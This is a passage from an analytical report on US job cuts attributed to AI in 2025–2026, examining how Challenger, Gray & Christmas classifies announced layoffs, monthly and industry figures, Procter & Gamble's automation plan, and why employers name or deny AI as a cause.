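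If his figures are right, each remaining person in those support teams produces about 47% more than before. McKinsey would be a better example than Accenture of AI doing employees' work, but the affected jobs are in research and administration. Consultants, including juniors, work in the part of the firm that is growing.

The strategy chief of Capgemini, a French competitor of Accenture, similarly said in March 2026 that AI was not killing off consulting the way people had expected, according to Fortune. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Accenture's growth by 35,000 employees is evidence for his claim, at least for the large technology consultancies.

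## How AI-cited cuts are counted, and what the counts show by industry

None of the five employers has said how many of its job cuts were due to AI, so national figures for AI-cited cuts depend on outsiders who read the announcements and decide what to count. The best-known figures come from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, and a single classification decision can change them substantially. The firm attributed 7% of the US job cuts announced in January 2026 to AI. Counting UPS's cuts under AI would have raised that share to 35%.

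### From an announcement to a total

The firm's tables and notes suggest that it works roughly like this:

1. An employer announces job cuts in a statement, on an earnings call or in a notice to a state labor department.
2. Challenger records the announced number, even if the employer gives a range or plans to spread the cuts over several years. Offers of early retirement can count too.
3. The firm assigns the cuts to one of 30 industries and to a state. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) explains that this is the state of the company's headquarters unless the announcement specifies another place.
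4. It chooses a reason, based on what the employer said.
5. It adds the cuts to the total for the month of the announcement, whenever the people actually leave.

Nobody checks whether the reason given for each cut is true, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warns that the count is not an independent measure of what drove them. CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes an economic calendar, cautions that the count also doesn't separate layoffs planned for the near future from later ones.

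Challenger counts each job cut under only one reason. In January 2026, the figures for 14 reasons add up to 108,435, the total for the month. When an employer gives several reasons, as Amazon did in October 2025, Challenger has to pick one or divide the jobs between them.

The labels also overlap. "Restructuring", "closing" and "voluntary severance" describe what an employer did, possibly because of AI, so the AI total may be too low. It may also be too high, if an employer mentions AI while cutting jobs mainly because sales are weak. Challenger follows employers' wording closely enough that its August 2026 table lists 2,500 cuts under "cattle shortage", the reason the meat company Tyson gave.

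Two cases from July 2026 show how much the wording matters in these counts. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), the payments company Visa said it was cutting 7% of its jobs to become more efficient, and that AI would change how its people work. Challenger counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a Bronx hospital system, eliminated the jobs of 12 utilization review nurses, who check whether treatment is necessary and meets insurers' rules, after it adopted software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing them, and hospital leaders called that misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger labeled the cuts "technological update (possibly AI)" and left them out of the AI total.

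Visa's statement was partly about the future, while Montefiore's software may already have been doing some of the nurses' work. An employer that openly cites AI for its cuts adds to the total whether or not AI has taken over any tasks. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, doesn't treat the total as a count of replaced workers either. According to CME Group, he said in April that the money for the jobs was going to AI even if the jobs themselves weren't.

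New York State asks employers about automation on its layoff-notice form. An official form leaves less room for vague language than a memo to staff, but it still relies on the employer's own answer. A layoff form also can't cover jobs that disappear through attrition or reduced hiring.

### How Challenger filed UPS, Amazon, Walmart and Dow

Challenger put UPS's plan to cut up to 30,000 positions under "contract loss", which came to 30,784 for January 2026, and Wallace (2026), in *Last month was the worst January for job cut announcements since 2009*, reported that UPS accounted for the bulk of them. AI came to 7,624. Those figures give very different shares depending on where the largest announcements go:

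- AI as published: 7,624 ÷ 108,435 = 7%
- AI plus the contract-loss cuts: 38,408 ÷ 108,435 = 35%
- AI plus the contract-loss cuts and Amazon's 16,000: 54,408 ÷ 108,435 = 50%

"Contract loss" is only loosely right, since UPS itself chose to carry fewer Amazon parcels. The firm's report also describes UPS as severing ties with Amazon, although UPS was keeping about half of the parcels. But "AI" would have been a worse label, because the fall in parcels accounts for far more of the cuts than technology does.

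Amazon's second round, of 16,000 cuts, can't have been counted under AI either, because the AI total for January was less than half that number. It fits "restructuring", which had 20,044 cuts. Blumenfeld reported that Andy Challenger said this round seemed to have more to do with overhiring and layers of management than with AI.

The firm may have counted Amazon's first round as AI-cited, since Beth Galetti's October 2025 memo named AI. The firm recorded 31,039 AI-cited cuts that month, according to Fortune (2025). If those included Amazon's 14,000, the cuts announced in that one memo made up 45% of the month's AI total and about a quarter of the AI total for 2025. The second round looks like the rest of the same plan, but it would then have added nothing to the AI total because Galetti's January message didn't mention AI.

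Challenger, Gray & Christmas seems to have counted Walmart's May 2026 changes under "relocation (domestic)". Its *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) lists exactly 1,000 cuts under that heading for the month, and 1,150 cuts in Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters. If so, all 1,000 people count as job cuts, including any who moved and kept their jobs. Goldman Sachs gave no number in its October 2025 memo, so Challenger had no figure to record from it.

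The chemical maker Dow was an early example of a manufacturer citing AI, attributing its January cuts to a shift toward AI and automation. Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts that month, most of them Dow's. If the firm that counts the cuts filed Dow's under AI, they probably made up more than half of January's AI total. But Dow named AI and automation together, so the count can't show how many of the jobs were cut because of either one.

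The chemical industry announced more job cuts in January than in any month since February 2016, when it announced 6,640. The 2016 cuts came mainly from Dow Chemical's merger with DuPont and had nothing to do with AI.

### AI-cited cuts in 2026, month by month

| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-cited cuts | AI share | Technology industry cuts, all reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% | 22,291 |
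| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | 15,503 |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | 9,867 |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | 6,103 |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | 16,375 with October |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | See September |
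| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |
| Total | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% | 178,450 |

Some of the February, September and October figures come from subtracting other months from the firm's running totals. AI became the most common stated reason for cuts in March, as Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) shows, and remained so through July. The 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May were the most in any month since Challenger began tracking AI as a reason in 2023. In August, AI ranked fourth, behind restructuring, economic conditions and closings, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026).

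AI-cited cuts fell by 97% between May and October, though AI systems did not become less capable. The monthly figures mostly depend on when large employers announce cuts and how they explain them. Technology companies strongly influenced the figures from January to October. AI-cited cuts rose steeply in the spring along with technology companies' cuts, and both were far lower by August.

The yearly figures are steadier. AI-cited cuts from January to November were 160% higher than in the same months of 2025, according to *Human Resources Director*, and they make up two-thirds of all AI-cited cuts recorded since 2023. But some of this growth may come from a change in how employers describe their cuts.

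By the end of August 2025, Challenger had attributed 20,219 cuts that year to "technological update", a label that included automation and possibly AI, and 10,375 to AI itself. It added no more cuts under "technological update" in the rest of 2025, while the AI total rose to 54,836. Employers may have started saying "AI" where they used to say "technology", or Challenger may have classified similar statements differently.

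Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), an economics blog post, tests how much the choice of label affects the figures. AI accounted for 4.5% of all cuts in 2025, or 6.2% if all cuts attributed to technological updates are included. The same adjustment has a larger effect on growth. If technological updates count as AI in both years, including the 1,365 cuts recorded under the two labels of that kind by August 2026, the increase in AI-attributed cuts falls from 160% to about 92%.

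AI's share of announced cuts also grew because other cuts fell. The federal government's cost-cutting drive, DOGE, accounted for 293,753 cuts in 2025, and total announced cuts from January to November were 41% lower in 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 AI-cited cuts would have been 12% of it instead of 21%.

### Which industries announced more cuts

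The next table covers cuts for all reasons, so a rise in an industry's total is not evidence that AI caused the increase. Most of the figures come from Blumenfeld. The 2025 totals for retail and warehousing come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), minus the cuts announced in December.

| Industry | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
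| Technology | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |
| Consumer products | 43,337 | 51,131 | +18% |
| Transportation | 16,777 | 45,685 | +172% |
| Food | 34,165 | 41,912 | +23% |
| Health care and products | 48,557 | 45,082 | −7% |
| Retail | About 92,000 | 20,932 | −77% |
| Warehousing | About 92,500 | 21,355 | −77% |
| All 30 industries | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

UPS accounts for the whole increase in transportation job cuts. Without its 30,000 cuts, the industry's 2026 total would be 15,685, about 7% lower than the year before.

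The large rise in transportation cuts and the large fall in warehousing cuts may also partly reflect a change in how Challenger classified cuts at UPS. UPS announced 20,000 cuts in April 2025, but the transportation total for all of 2025 was only 19,855, so Challenger can't have counted all of them under transportation, as it did with UPS's 30,000 cuts in January 2026. Warehousing is the most likely category for the 2025 cuts. If Challenger had also counted the 30,000 there, warehousing cuts would be down 44% instead of 77%, and transportation cuts would be down too.

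Warehousing companies announced 47,878 job cuts in October 2025, more than half of the industry's total for the year, CME Group reported. That month, UPS gave investors new and much higher figures for its job cuts, so it may account for many of the industry's October cuts.

Retail had a similar peak. More than 80% of its cuts for January to November 2025 came in the first five months, so the number fell in 2026 mostly because those cuts were not repeated. Bankruptcies and closures of stores, offices and plants were common reasons for US job cuts in early 2025, and retailers probably made many of those cuts.

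Amazon is missing from the retail figures because Challenger counts it as a technology company. Moving Amazon's 16,000 cuts of January 2026 to retail would raise retail's 2026 total to about 37,000, still only 40% of its 2025 total. The classification matters more when judging whether AI-cited cuts have spread beyond tech. If Amazon cites AI when it cuts staff who run its shopping site, those cuts will be counted under technology.

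Announced cuts can also fall while automation increases, because neither attrition at Amazon's Stone Mountain warehouse nor Walmart's flat headcount necessarily appears in the count.

### How many AI-cited cuts came from outside tech

Challenger's full monthly reports have one table of cuts by industry and another by reason, but none that combines the two. If AI-cited cuts in a month outnumber all cuts by technology companies, at least the difference must come from other industries.

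In May, the difference was only 337. But financial technology companies, which Challenger counts separately, announced 5,731 cuts that month and cited AI for most of them. At least 2,866 AI-cited cuts therefore came from outside the technology industry as Challenger defines it, although financial technology is closely related to that industry. In July, at least 1,103 AI-cited cuts came from outside the technology industry, and Visa may account for many of them.

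In November, by contrast, employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, while technology companies announced only 6,949 cuts for all reasons. At least 14,043 of the AI-cited cuts, or two-thirds, therefore came from other industries.

These monthly minimums total about 18,000, or 13% of AI-cited cuts in 2026. Including Dow would raise the share to roughly 15%. The true share must be higher, because some technology companies cut jobs for other reasons, but the tables don't show by how much. In July, Andy Challenger still described AI-related cuts as limited outside the technology sector. By then, health care companies had announced 34,426 cuts that year, none attributed to AI. Challenger's firm had only ever recorded one AI-cited cut in health care, of 39 jobs at a California telehealth company in October 2025.

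After the November figures came out, he said that AI was "back in a big way". The insurers' record also came that month, but insurers and technology companies together announced only 12,660 cuts for all reasons. At least 8,332 of the AI-cited cuts therefore came from other industries, and most of those probably came from one company.

### Procter & Gamble's plan to 2030

Procter & Gamble (P&G) makes household goods such as detergent and diapers. On November 19, 2026, its chief product supply officer, Luc Reynaert, told investors that the company would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 as it automated more of the work. The cuts include contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026).

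P&G had earlier said that the affected areas employed 52,000 people in 35 countries, according to trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). The plan therefore covers roughly 10,400 to 15,600 jobs.

Challenger doesn't publish the number it recorded for P&G, but it probably used 15,600, the top of the range. Announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 in November from 1,380 a year earlier. Consumer products companies across the country announced 16,807. Both totals are large enough to include 15,600 cuts by P&G, but not many more.

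If that is the right number, P&G had a remarkable effect on the month's statistics:

| November 2026 | As published | Without 15,600 jobs at P&G |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 75,321 | 59,721 |
| Change from November 2025 | +6% | −16% |
| Consumer products, change for the year to date | +18% | −18% |
| AI-cited cuts, if P&G's were among them | 20,992 | 5,392 |

Many of these jobs are outside the United States, and P&G has four years to cut them. If P&G spreads the 15,600 cuts evenly to the end of 2030, it will cut about 320 jobs a month across 35 countries. A 30% reduction over four years means losing about 8.5% of the workforce each year, so P&G could achieve much of the reduction by not replacing people who leave.

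P&G named AI among its reasons, Human Resources Director reported, so these are AI-cited cuts. It is less clear whether AI is the main technology involved. Product supply means making and moving goods, and the machines that fill, pack and carry bottles of detergent are more like UPS's conveyors than like a chatbot. P&G had also been working for several years on Supply 3.0, a program to improve its supply chain. If Challenger counted P&G's cuts under its separate label for "technological update (automation)", the AI share for November would drop from 28% to about 7%.

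Cost is a better alternative explanation for P&G's cuts than weak demand, since its sales for July to September were up 4% from a year earlier, excluding acquisitions and exchange rates. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, reported that the company was tying $10 billion of planned savings to automation across its plants and supply chain. Morningstar put the savings at $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, which is compatible if the $10 billion is a total over several years. Even with 15,600 jobs gone, $1.8 billion a year is about $115,000 per job, which is high for factory and warehouse workers in 35 countries, and P&G expects only part of the savings to come from the smaller workforce.

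In August, P&G and the cosmetics maker Estée Lauder had already helped push cuts by consumer products companies to 10,057. Only 3,462 cuts across all industries cited AI that month, so Challenger must have attributed at least 6,595 of the consumer products cuts to other reasons. Within three months, consumer goods makers went from cutting thousands of jobs mostly without citing AI to leading the cuts in the month when AI returned.

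### Goldman's tally of AI layoffs

Goldman Sachs names AI in its own plans, and its economists also track the technology's effects. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that two of them, Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Their count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason.

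Challenger had recorded 193,226 cuts since 2023 by the end of October, so Goldman's figure is about 15,000, or 8%, higher. Challenger's total through November, 214,218, is slightly higher than Goldman's because it includes another 20,992 cuts from that month.

The two tallies agree closely on recent months. For October 2026, Goldman counts about 1,200 cuts and Challenger 1,265. The difference must have built up earlier, most likely because Goldman's economists attributed a few announcements to AI that Challenger attributed to another cause. Either Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January 2026 or the 20,219 cuts attributed to technological updates in 2025 would more than cover the gap. Goldman may also have included some employers based outside the United States, which Challenger leaves out.

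The Goldman and Challenger tallies both start from what employers announce, so their agreement is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts. Both also leave out jobs that employers never fill. Neither would count the 160,000 U.S. hires that Amazon's robotics team aimed to avoid by 2027, a number equal to more than three-quarters of Goldman's tally.

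## Why a company names AI, or denies it, when it cuts staff

The tallies of cuts attributed to AI are based on the reasons employers give, and employers have motives both for naming AI and for keeping quiet about it. Investors may welcome news that a company can do more with fewer people. But the remaining staff may worry about their own jobs, and customers may take offense.

### Five routes from AI to a job cut

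When a company cuts staff, AI may already do their work, or the company may expect it to. Spending on AI may compete with payroll for money, or the company may use AI as an excuse for a cut made for other reasons. AI may also contribute to a cut that the company blames on something else to avoid anger. The table lists evidence that would support each explanation and tests each one on one employer.

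| Route | Evidence that would show it | Test on one employer |
|---|---|---|
| AI already does the task | The system handled the work before people left, and service held up afterward | UPS processes far more customs entries with AI, but it linked no job cuts to this |
| Managers expect AI to do the task | The cut came first, and targets already assumed the savings | Goldman Sachs counted on savings before its teams had made the case for their AI projects, which fits |
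| AI spending takes the payroll money | Budgets show money moving from salaries to chips, data centers or software | Amazon cut office jobs while spending more on AI, which fits, but it never specified the "biggest bets" it was funding |
| AI is cover for weak demand or overhiring | Sales fell or hiring ran far ahead of them, and the affected teams made little use of AI | Accenture's growth had slowed, but its consultants were busy and it soon added more staff than it had lost, so weak demand is at most part of the reason |
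| AI plays a part, but the company denies it | Internal plans contradict the denial | Walmart had made similar office cuts in the two previous springs, which supports its denial |

Steady output after a layoff doesn't prove that AI took over the work, because contractors may be doing it. Paul Osterman, a professor emeritus of human resources management at MIT, estimates that 35% of the American workforce are "disposable workers" such as contractors, freelancers and gig workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEOs blame AI for layoffs*). The conservative official count for 2023 was 4.3%.

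### Cuts made before the gains arrived

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 top executives in 11 countries for the Return on AI Institute. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that, in anticipation of AI, 60% of organizations had reduced headcount and 90% had slowed or frozen hiring. Cuts made or planned in anticipation of AI were thirty times as common as cuts that followed from AI already in use. If both figures count organizations, only about 2% had cut jobs because of AI already in use.

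The comparison is lopsided because it includes planned cuts on only one side. HRTech Cube's *Study* notes that the institute is also the research partner of Scaled Agile. Scaled Agile sells business training, and the report recommends training leaders and staff.

Executives reported far less change in a much larger survey, described in a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US nonprofit. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and more than 90% of their firms had seen no measurable effect of AI on employment, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. If so few firms noticed any effect, 60% of typical companies are unlikely to have cut staff because of AI. Davenport and Srinivasan probably reached companies that were unusually committed to AI, or counted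 very small cuts.

The most useful survey for judging motives comes from Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, which don't sell AI products. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) collected 748 responses from finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026 on how much AI itself had changed employment. They weighted the answers to match the mix of industries and company sizes in the US economy. The executives expected AI to lower total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with losses at large companies and modest gains at small ones.

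That small total came from many companies, with 44% of those in the same survey planning some AI-related cuts. The researchers scaled these up to about 502,000 jobs nationally, Fortune (2026) reported. Challenger had recorded 142,393 AI-cited cuts by the end of November, or 28% of that number. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey's is a net change in employment and Challenger's is a count of announcements. But if the executives' forecast was about right, most of the jobs were lost through attrition, slower hiring or layoffs that employers explained in some other way.

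The executives also credited AI with raising labor productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, more than the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to it would imply. Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue from these gains may arrive later. If it doesn't, some companies will have cut staff because they overestimated the gains.

Among companies that invested in AI, those that wanted better products had clearly larger productivity gains than the others, but those that rated lower labor costs as a very important reason for investing did not.

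Gartner, a research and advisory firm, found something similar when it surveyed 350 executives at businesses with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the businesses that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*). Companies with high returns on the technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as those with low or negative returns.

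If AI were doing the work of the people who left, the companies where it worked best should have cut the most staff, unless they used the gains to grow. Helen Poitevin, who worked on the study, described the cuts as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts", which also fits the finance executives' answers.

### How many employers hired again

An employer that cuts jobs too early may have to fill them again. Careerminds, which sells outplacement services, surveyed employers that had laid people off because of AI. Nearly a third had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half, Human Resources Director reported. On average, then, the employers had refilled between 26% and 60% of the roles.

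The staffing firm Robert Half, which earns fees when companies hire, found that 32% of managers who had eliminated a role because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar role. Mission Cloud, a cloud services vendor, cites that figure alongside a Gartner forecast that employers will reverse half of all cuts blamed on AI by 2027.

Some leaders in the Careerminds survey said their AI tools had underperformed or needed more human insight than expected, which is good evidence of a failed forecast. Rehiring alone is weaker evidence, because a company that blamed AI for cuts caused by a bad year would also hire again when sales recovered. Accenture's later growth fits neither explanation, since the company said it wanted people with different skills.

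### Whether investors reward the mention of AI

Executives have a reason to name AI if doing so lifts the share price. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told The Irish Times (2026) that he thought companies had announced many of the cuts to "impress" investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Cisco's shares jumped 13% after it announced 4,000 layoffs in May 2026. A single jump is weak evidence that naming AI lifts share prices, because shares also react to any other news released with a layoff.

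Layoff announcements don't appear to raise share prices reliably. Mark Ma, who researches how technology changes business, and colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. Ma wrote in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share-price return after the layoff announcements was close to zero. Some companies' shares did rise, including those of the payments company Block.

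Goldman Sachs, which also cites AI in its own plans, found that shares fell about 2% on average after layoffs that companies presented as automation or restructuring, and fell further when companies said "restructuring", according to Particle.news' *Goldman Sachs Finds ‘AI’ Layoff Announcements Now Drive Stock Declines*.

CNBC made a simpler tally of 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25% (Briefs, 2026). This is very weak evidence of a penalty, because if each share were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more of the 23 would be down about a third of the time. Other news in the months after the announcements could also have contributed to the falls. Briefs describes the companies as members of the S&P 500 but includes Fiverr, which isn't one.

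These averages don't show how investors would have reacted to a different explanation. Suppose a company's shares would fall 2% if it blamed weak sales for a cut but wouldn't move if it blamed AI. Naming AI would then save shareholders 2%, even though a researcher would measure a return of zero. The steeper falls Goldman found when companies cited "restructuring" fit this idea, but those companies may also have been in worse trouble.

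Executives' motives depend on how they expect investors to react, which may differ from how investors do react. Fox Business' *January layoffs rose to the highest level for the month since 2009* quoted Andy Challenger's comment on AI and the job cuts announced in January 2026, that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". Chief executives may also want to protect their own jobs. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reported that half of the 604 chief executives surveyed by BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, believed that keeping their job depended on getting AI right by 2026.

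The same article suggests that some chief executives link layoffs to AI to push the remaining staff to adopt it. Kevin Oakes, whose firm i4cp sells research to personnel departments, similarly argued that companies were using layoffs to speed up adaptation to AI. But his examples in *The AI layoff wave is just beginning* (Oakes, 2025) included UPS's 48,000 job cuts, which had much more to do with its Amazon parcel business.

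Fear may also be a poor way to get people to use AI. Ma and colleagues analyzed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers, and found that comments on AI were much more negative than the reviews overall. Companies whose staff felt worse about AI tended to be less productive, though bad management could easily cause both.

### The case that AI is mostly an excuse

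Osterman thinks companies are mostly using AI as a cover story. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI was "a perfect excuse to justify big layoffs" because it made the decision seem to be the technology's fault. He said companies have long used recessions the same way, to let go of people they already wanted to lose. He said of the talk of smaller and more productive teams, "They've been saying that for 20 years." He considers it new that some companies quietly admit they don't want more workers.

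In May 2026, for example, the website builder Wix announced it would cut about 20% of its staff, or just over 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Avishai Abrahami, cited both AI and the strength of the Israeli shekel against the dollar. A stronger shekel makes Israeli salaries more expensive for a company that earns dollars, so Wix had a reason to cut jobs even without AI.

Other employers may cite AI to avoid giving a less flattering reason. The research firm Oxford Economics suspected some were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real problem was past overhiring, according to Fortune (2026). Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, thought companies also preferred blaming AI to admitting that they had struggled with tariffs or falling immigration, Fortune (2026) reported. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business at Georgetown University, told Quartz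 that AI is hard to disprove as a reason because its effects are complex.

These arguments establish a motive, and Amazon's rapid hiring before its layoffs shows that there is sometimes another possible cause. They don't show how many of the cuts attributed to AI had a different main cause. In *Forget Layoffs*, Gartner judges 79% of AI layoffs to be unrelated to AI, but says that in those cases the companies were moving people and budgets into work on AI products and services. AI was therefore part of the reason for those cuts, even though it wasn't doing the jobs.

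Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was some AI-washing and some real displacement. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the story that links AI to job losses "just too lazy", according to Business Chief (2026). Both men's companies sell AI or the chips it runs on, so they have an interest in people not blaming AI for layoffs.

### The reply that AI takes the money

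Osterman's argument can be answered even if AI is bad at the work. Andy Challenger, quoted by Lichtenberg, says AI takes "the money for those roles" whether or not it replaces the jobs. By that reasoning, a company that cuts 1,000 people to pay for data centers is telling the truth when it names AI, even though it has automated none of their tasks.

Some large technology companies have said they cut jobs to help fund AI investment. Meta cut roughly 8,000 jobs in May 2026, citing efficiency and savings to offset its spending on AI infrastructure, according to Tech Brew. Ma and colleagues found that some companies began layoffs before they invested heavily in AI, to free up capital. Goldman's share-price study is consistent with this, because the companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and weaker profit growth, than others in their industries.

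Brad Conger, chief investment officer at the investment firm Hirtle Callaghan, argued in Fortune (2026) that companies in general were trimming payroll to offset their spending on AI. His firm had bought five AI software products in six months and found them better at small functions than at whole jobs.

Outside the companies that build AI infrastructure, AI spending is often too small to require job cuts to pay for it. The median company in the finance executives' survey expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than the cost of one typical office employee. The average was $8.3 million, pulled up by a few very large companies. The companies averaged 2,715 employees, so that is about $3,000 per employee. If a job costs $100,000 a year, a company with average spending and staff would have to cut 83 jobs, or 3% of its staff, to cover the full amount from payroll.

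Payroll cuts can ease a company's cash flow or reassure its lenders, but they can fund only a small share of AI investment. Goldman's economists estimate companies' AI-related capital spending worldwide at more than $1 trillion for 2026. If each of the 142,393 AI-cited job cuts in the United States saved $150,000 a year, the total would be about $21 billion, or roughly 2% of that spending.

Challenger's point therefore fits Amazon, which builds data centers, much better than it fits UPS, which planned to lower its capital spending. The distinction also affects whether the jobs might return, because a company that cut staff to pay for chips could hire again once it finishes building, while one whose software does the work doesn't need to.

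### Reasons to keep AI out of the announcement

Employers may also understate AI's part. IT Brew (2025) reported that by July 2025, Challenger had attributed only 75 job cuts that year to AI but about 20,000 to "technological updates". The firm said that many companies describe AI-related changes more broadly. Some of those employers may have deliberately avoided mentioning AI, although a company that installs new accounting software has no reason to call it AI.

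Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, has accused other technology leaders of avoiding the subject. He told Bloomberg in 2025 that they were "slightly not to the point" about the massive change he saw coming to office work, according to Fortune (2026).

By the summer of 2026, more executives were denying that AI replaced people. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) reports that in August Axios reviewed recent statements by leaders at Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft. All of them rejected the idea of swapping workers directly for AI but accepted that it was changing skills or how people work. Amazon, which had left AI out of its January message to staff, now said the 16,000 cuts had nothing to do with its use of AI.

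That statement appears in 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. The MIT economist David Autor told the Journal that technology leaders may have changed their tone because they noticed that the job market wasn't changing as fast as they expected, or because they realized that it was bad business to say their product would wreck the economy. The second reason applies mainly to companies that sell AI. A retailer such as Walmart has more to fear from its own staff and customers.

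Executives' private beliefs seem to have changed too. In surveys by the strategy consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to lead to large layoffs fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Executives have less reason to try to impress a pollster than investors, so the drop favors Autor's first explanation.

*CEOs planning job cuts* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another poll, by Mercer, which sells personnel consulting. The vast majority of the 825 top executives and 1,650 personnel leaders surveyed expected AI-driven layoffs at their companies within two years. Yet nearly nine in ten of 400 US chief executives told KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, that they expected to hire more people, according to *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (International Business Times, 2026). The results of all three polls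 could be true if most companies plan small AI-related cuts in some departments and growth in others, much as Accenture did.

### Why press releases can't settle the argument

A company might say "AI allows us to work in leaner teams" because its AI tools work, because it hopes they will, because its budget is tight, or because it wants an excuse for the cuts. A denial is no easier to interpret, because "AI did not replace these workers" can be accurate even when the money for their salaries went to AI.

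Outsiders also can't know what the company would have done without AI. Without language models, Amazon might have removed the same managers or fewer of them, and its executives may not know which. Several people usually decide on a large layoff, and one may be counting on new software while another wants to undo past hiring.

Better evidence would come from records that companies rarely publish, such as the tasks of each person who left, the workload before and after, the share that software handled, and spending on contractors. In its October 2026 article on AI-blamed cuts, Human Resources Director suggests a simpler first test, which is whether the plan specifies the work to be redesigned. If it doesn't, it looks a lot like plain cost cutting. Allstate's old claim that technology had made 550 auto adjusters unnecessary passes that test, and an outsider with the claims figures could check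 whether the remaining adjusters were handling more cars.

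## Had replacement begun? The argument of May 2026 against the employment data

National employment data can help show whether AI is replacing workers on a large scale, though not why any one employer cut jobs. If AI is replacing workers on that scale, layoffs should rise, or hiring should slow most in the jobs that AI does best.

### The argument

Several commentators argued in the spring of 2026 that replacement had already begun. Their case has three premises:

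1. Large employers outside the tech industry are cutting jobs.
2. They are doing so because AI can do the work.
3. The cuts will spread to other employers.

Dara argued mainly from incentives. Companies have good reason to prefer machines, which don't draw salaries, join unions or fall sick. He thought offices would be affected before factories. But his main example of actual layoffs was Meta, a tech company.

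According to an April opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), the Finland-based bank Nordea had cut about 1,500 jobs because of AI, and the British bank Close Brothers had cut hundreds more. Robert Reich cited Amazon's office layoffs as his example.

The blogger daveshap (2026), in *How the Post-Labor Economy Is Building Itself*, thought it hardly mattered whether AI had caused each layoff. Executives could now tell shareholders that AI had made jobs obsolete, and shareholders would see the cuts as a strategy instead of an admission of failure. That may explain why more companies cite AI, but it can't show that replacement has begun.

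The third premise relied on forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025). A year later Nordqvist cited Mercer's 16-country survey as evidence that AI layoffs were "no longer theoretical".

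The argument that AI had begun replacing workers looked most plausible in May 2026, when employers cited AI for 40% of the job cuts they announced (Miami Herald, 2026). Even then, the evidence conflicted. In *The Daily Scrape*, a newsletter on AI and work, brentorrell (2026) reported on May 28 that Stanford researchers had found a 16% relative fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, while official figures showed lower unemployment in exposed occupations than in others.

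### Layoffs stayed low

UPS, Amazon and other large employers outside software were cutting jobs, but layoffs overall were no higher than usual. Some large employers are always cutting jobs, so the argument that replacement had begun depends on an increase in layoffs.

US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, or 1% of their employees, according to Labor Department figures that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. The cuts announced by UPS, Amazon, Walmart and Accenture between September 2025 and May 2026 total about 73,000. At September's rate, US employers would lay off nearly 13 million people in eight months. The 73,000 would be about 0.6% of that, even if all of them were US layoffs.

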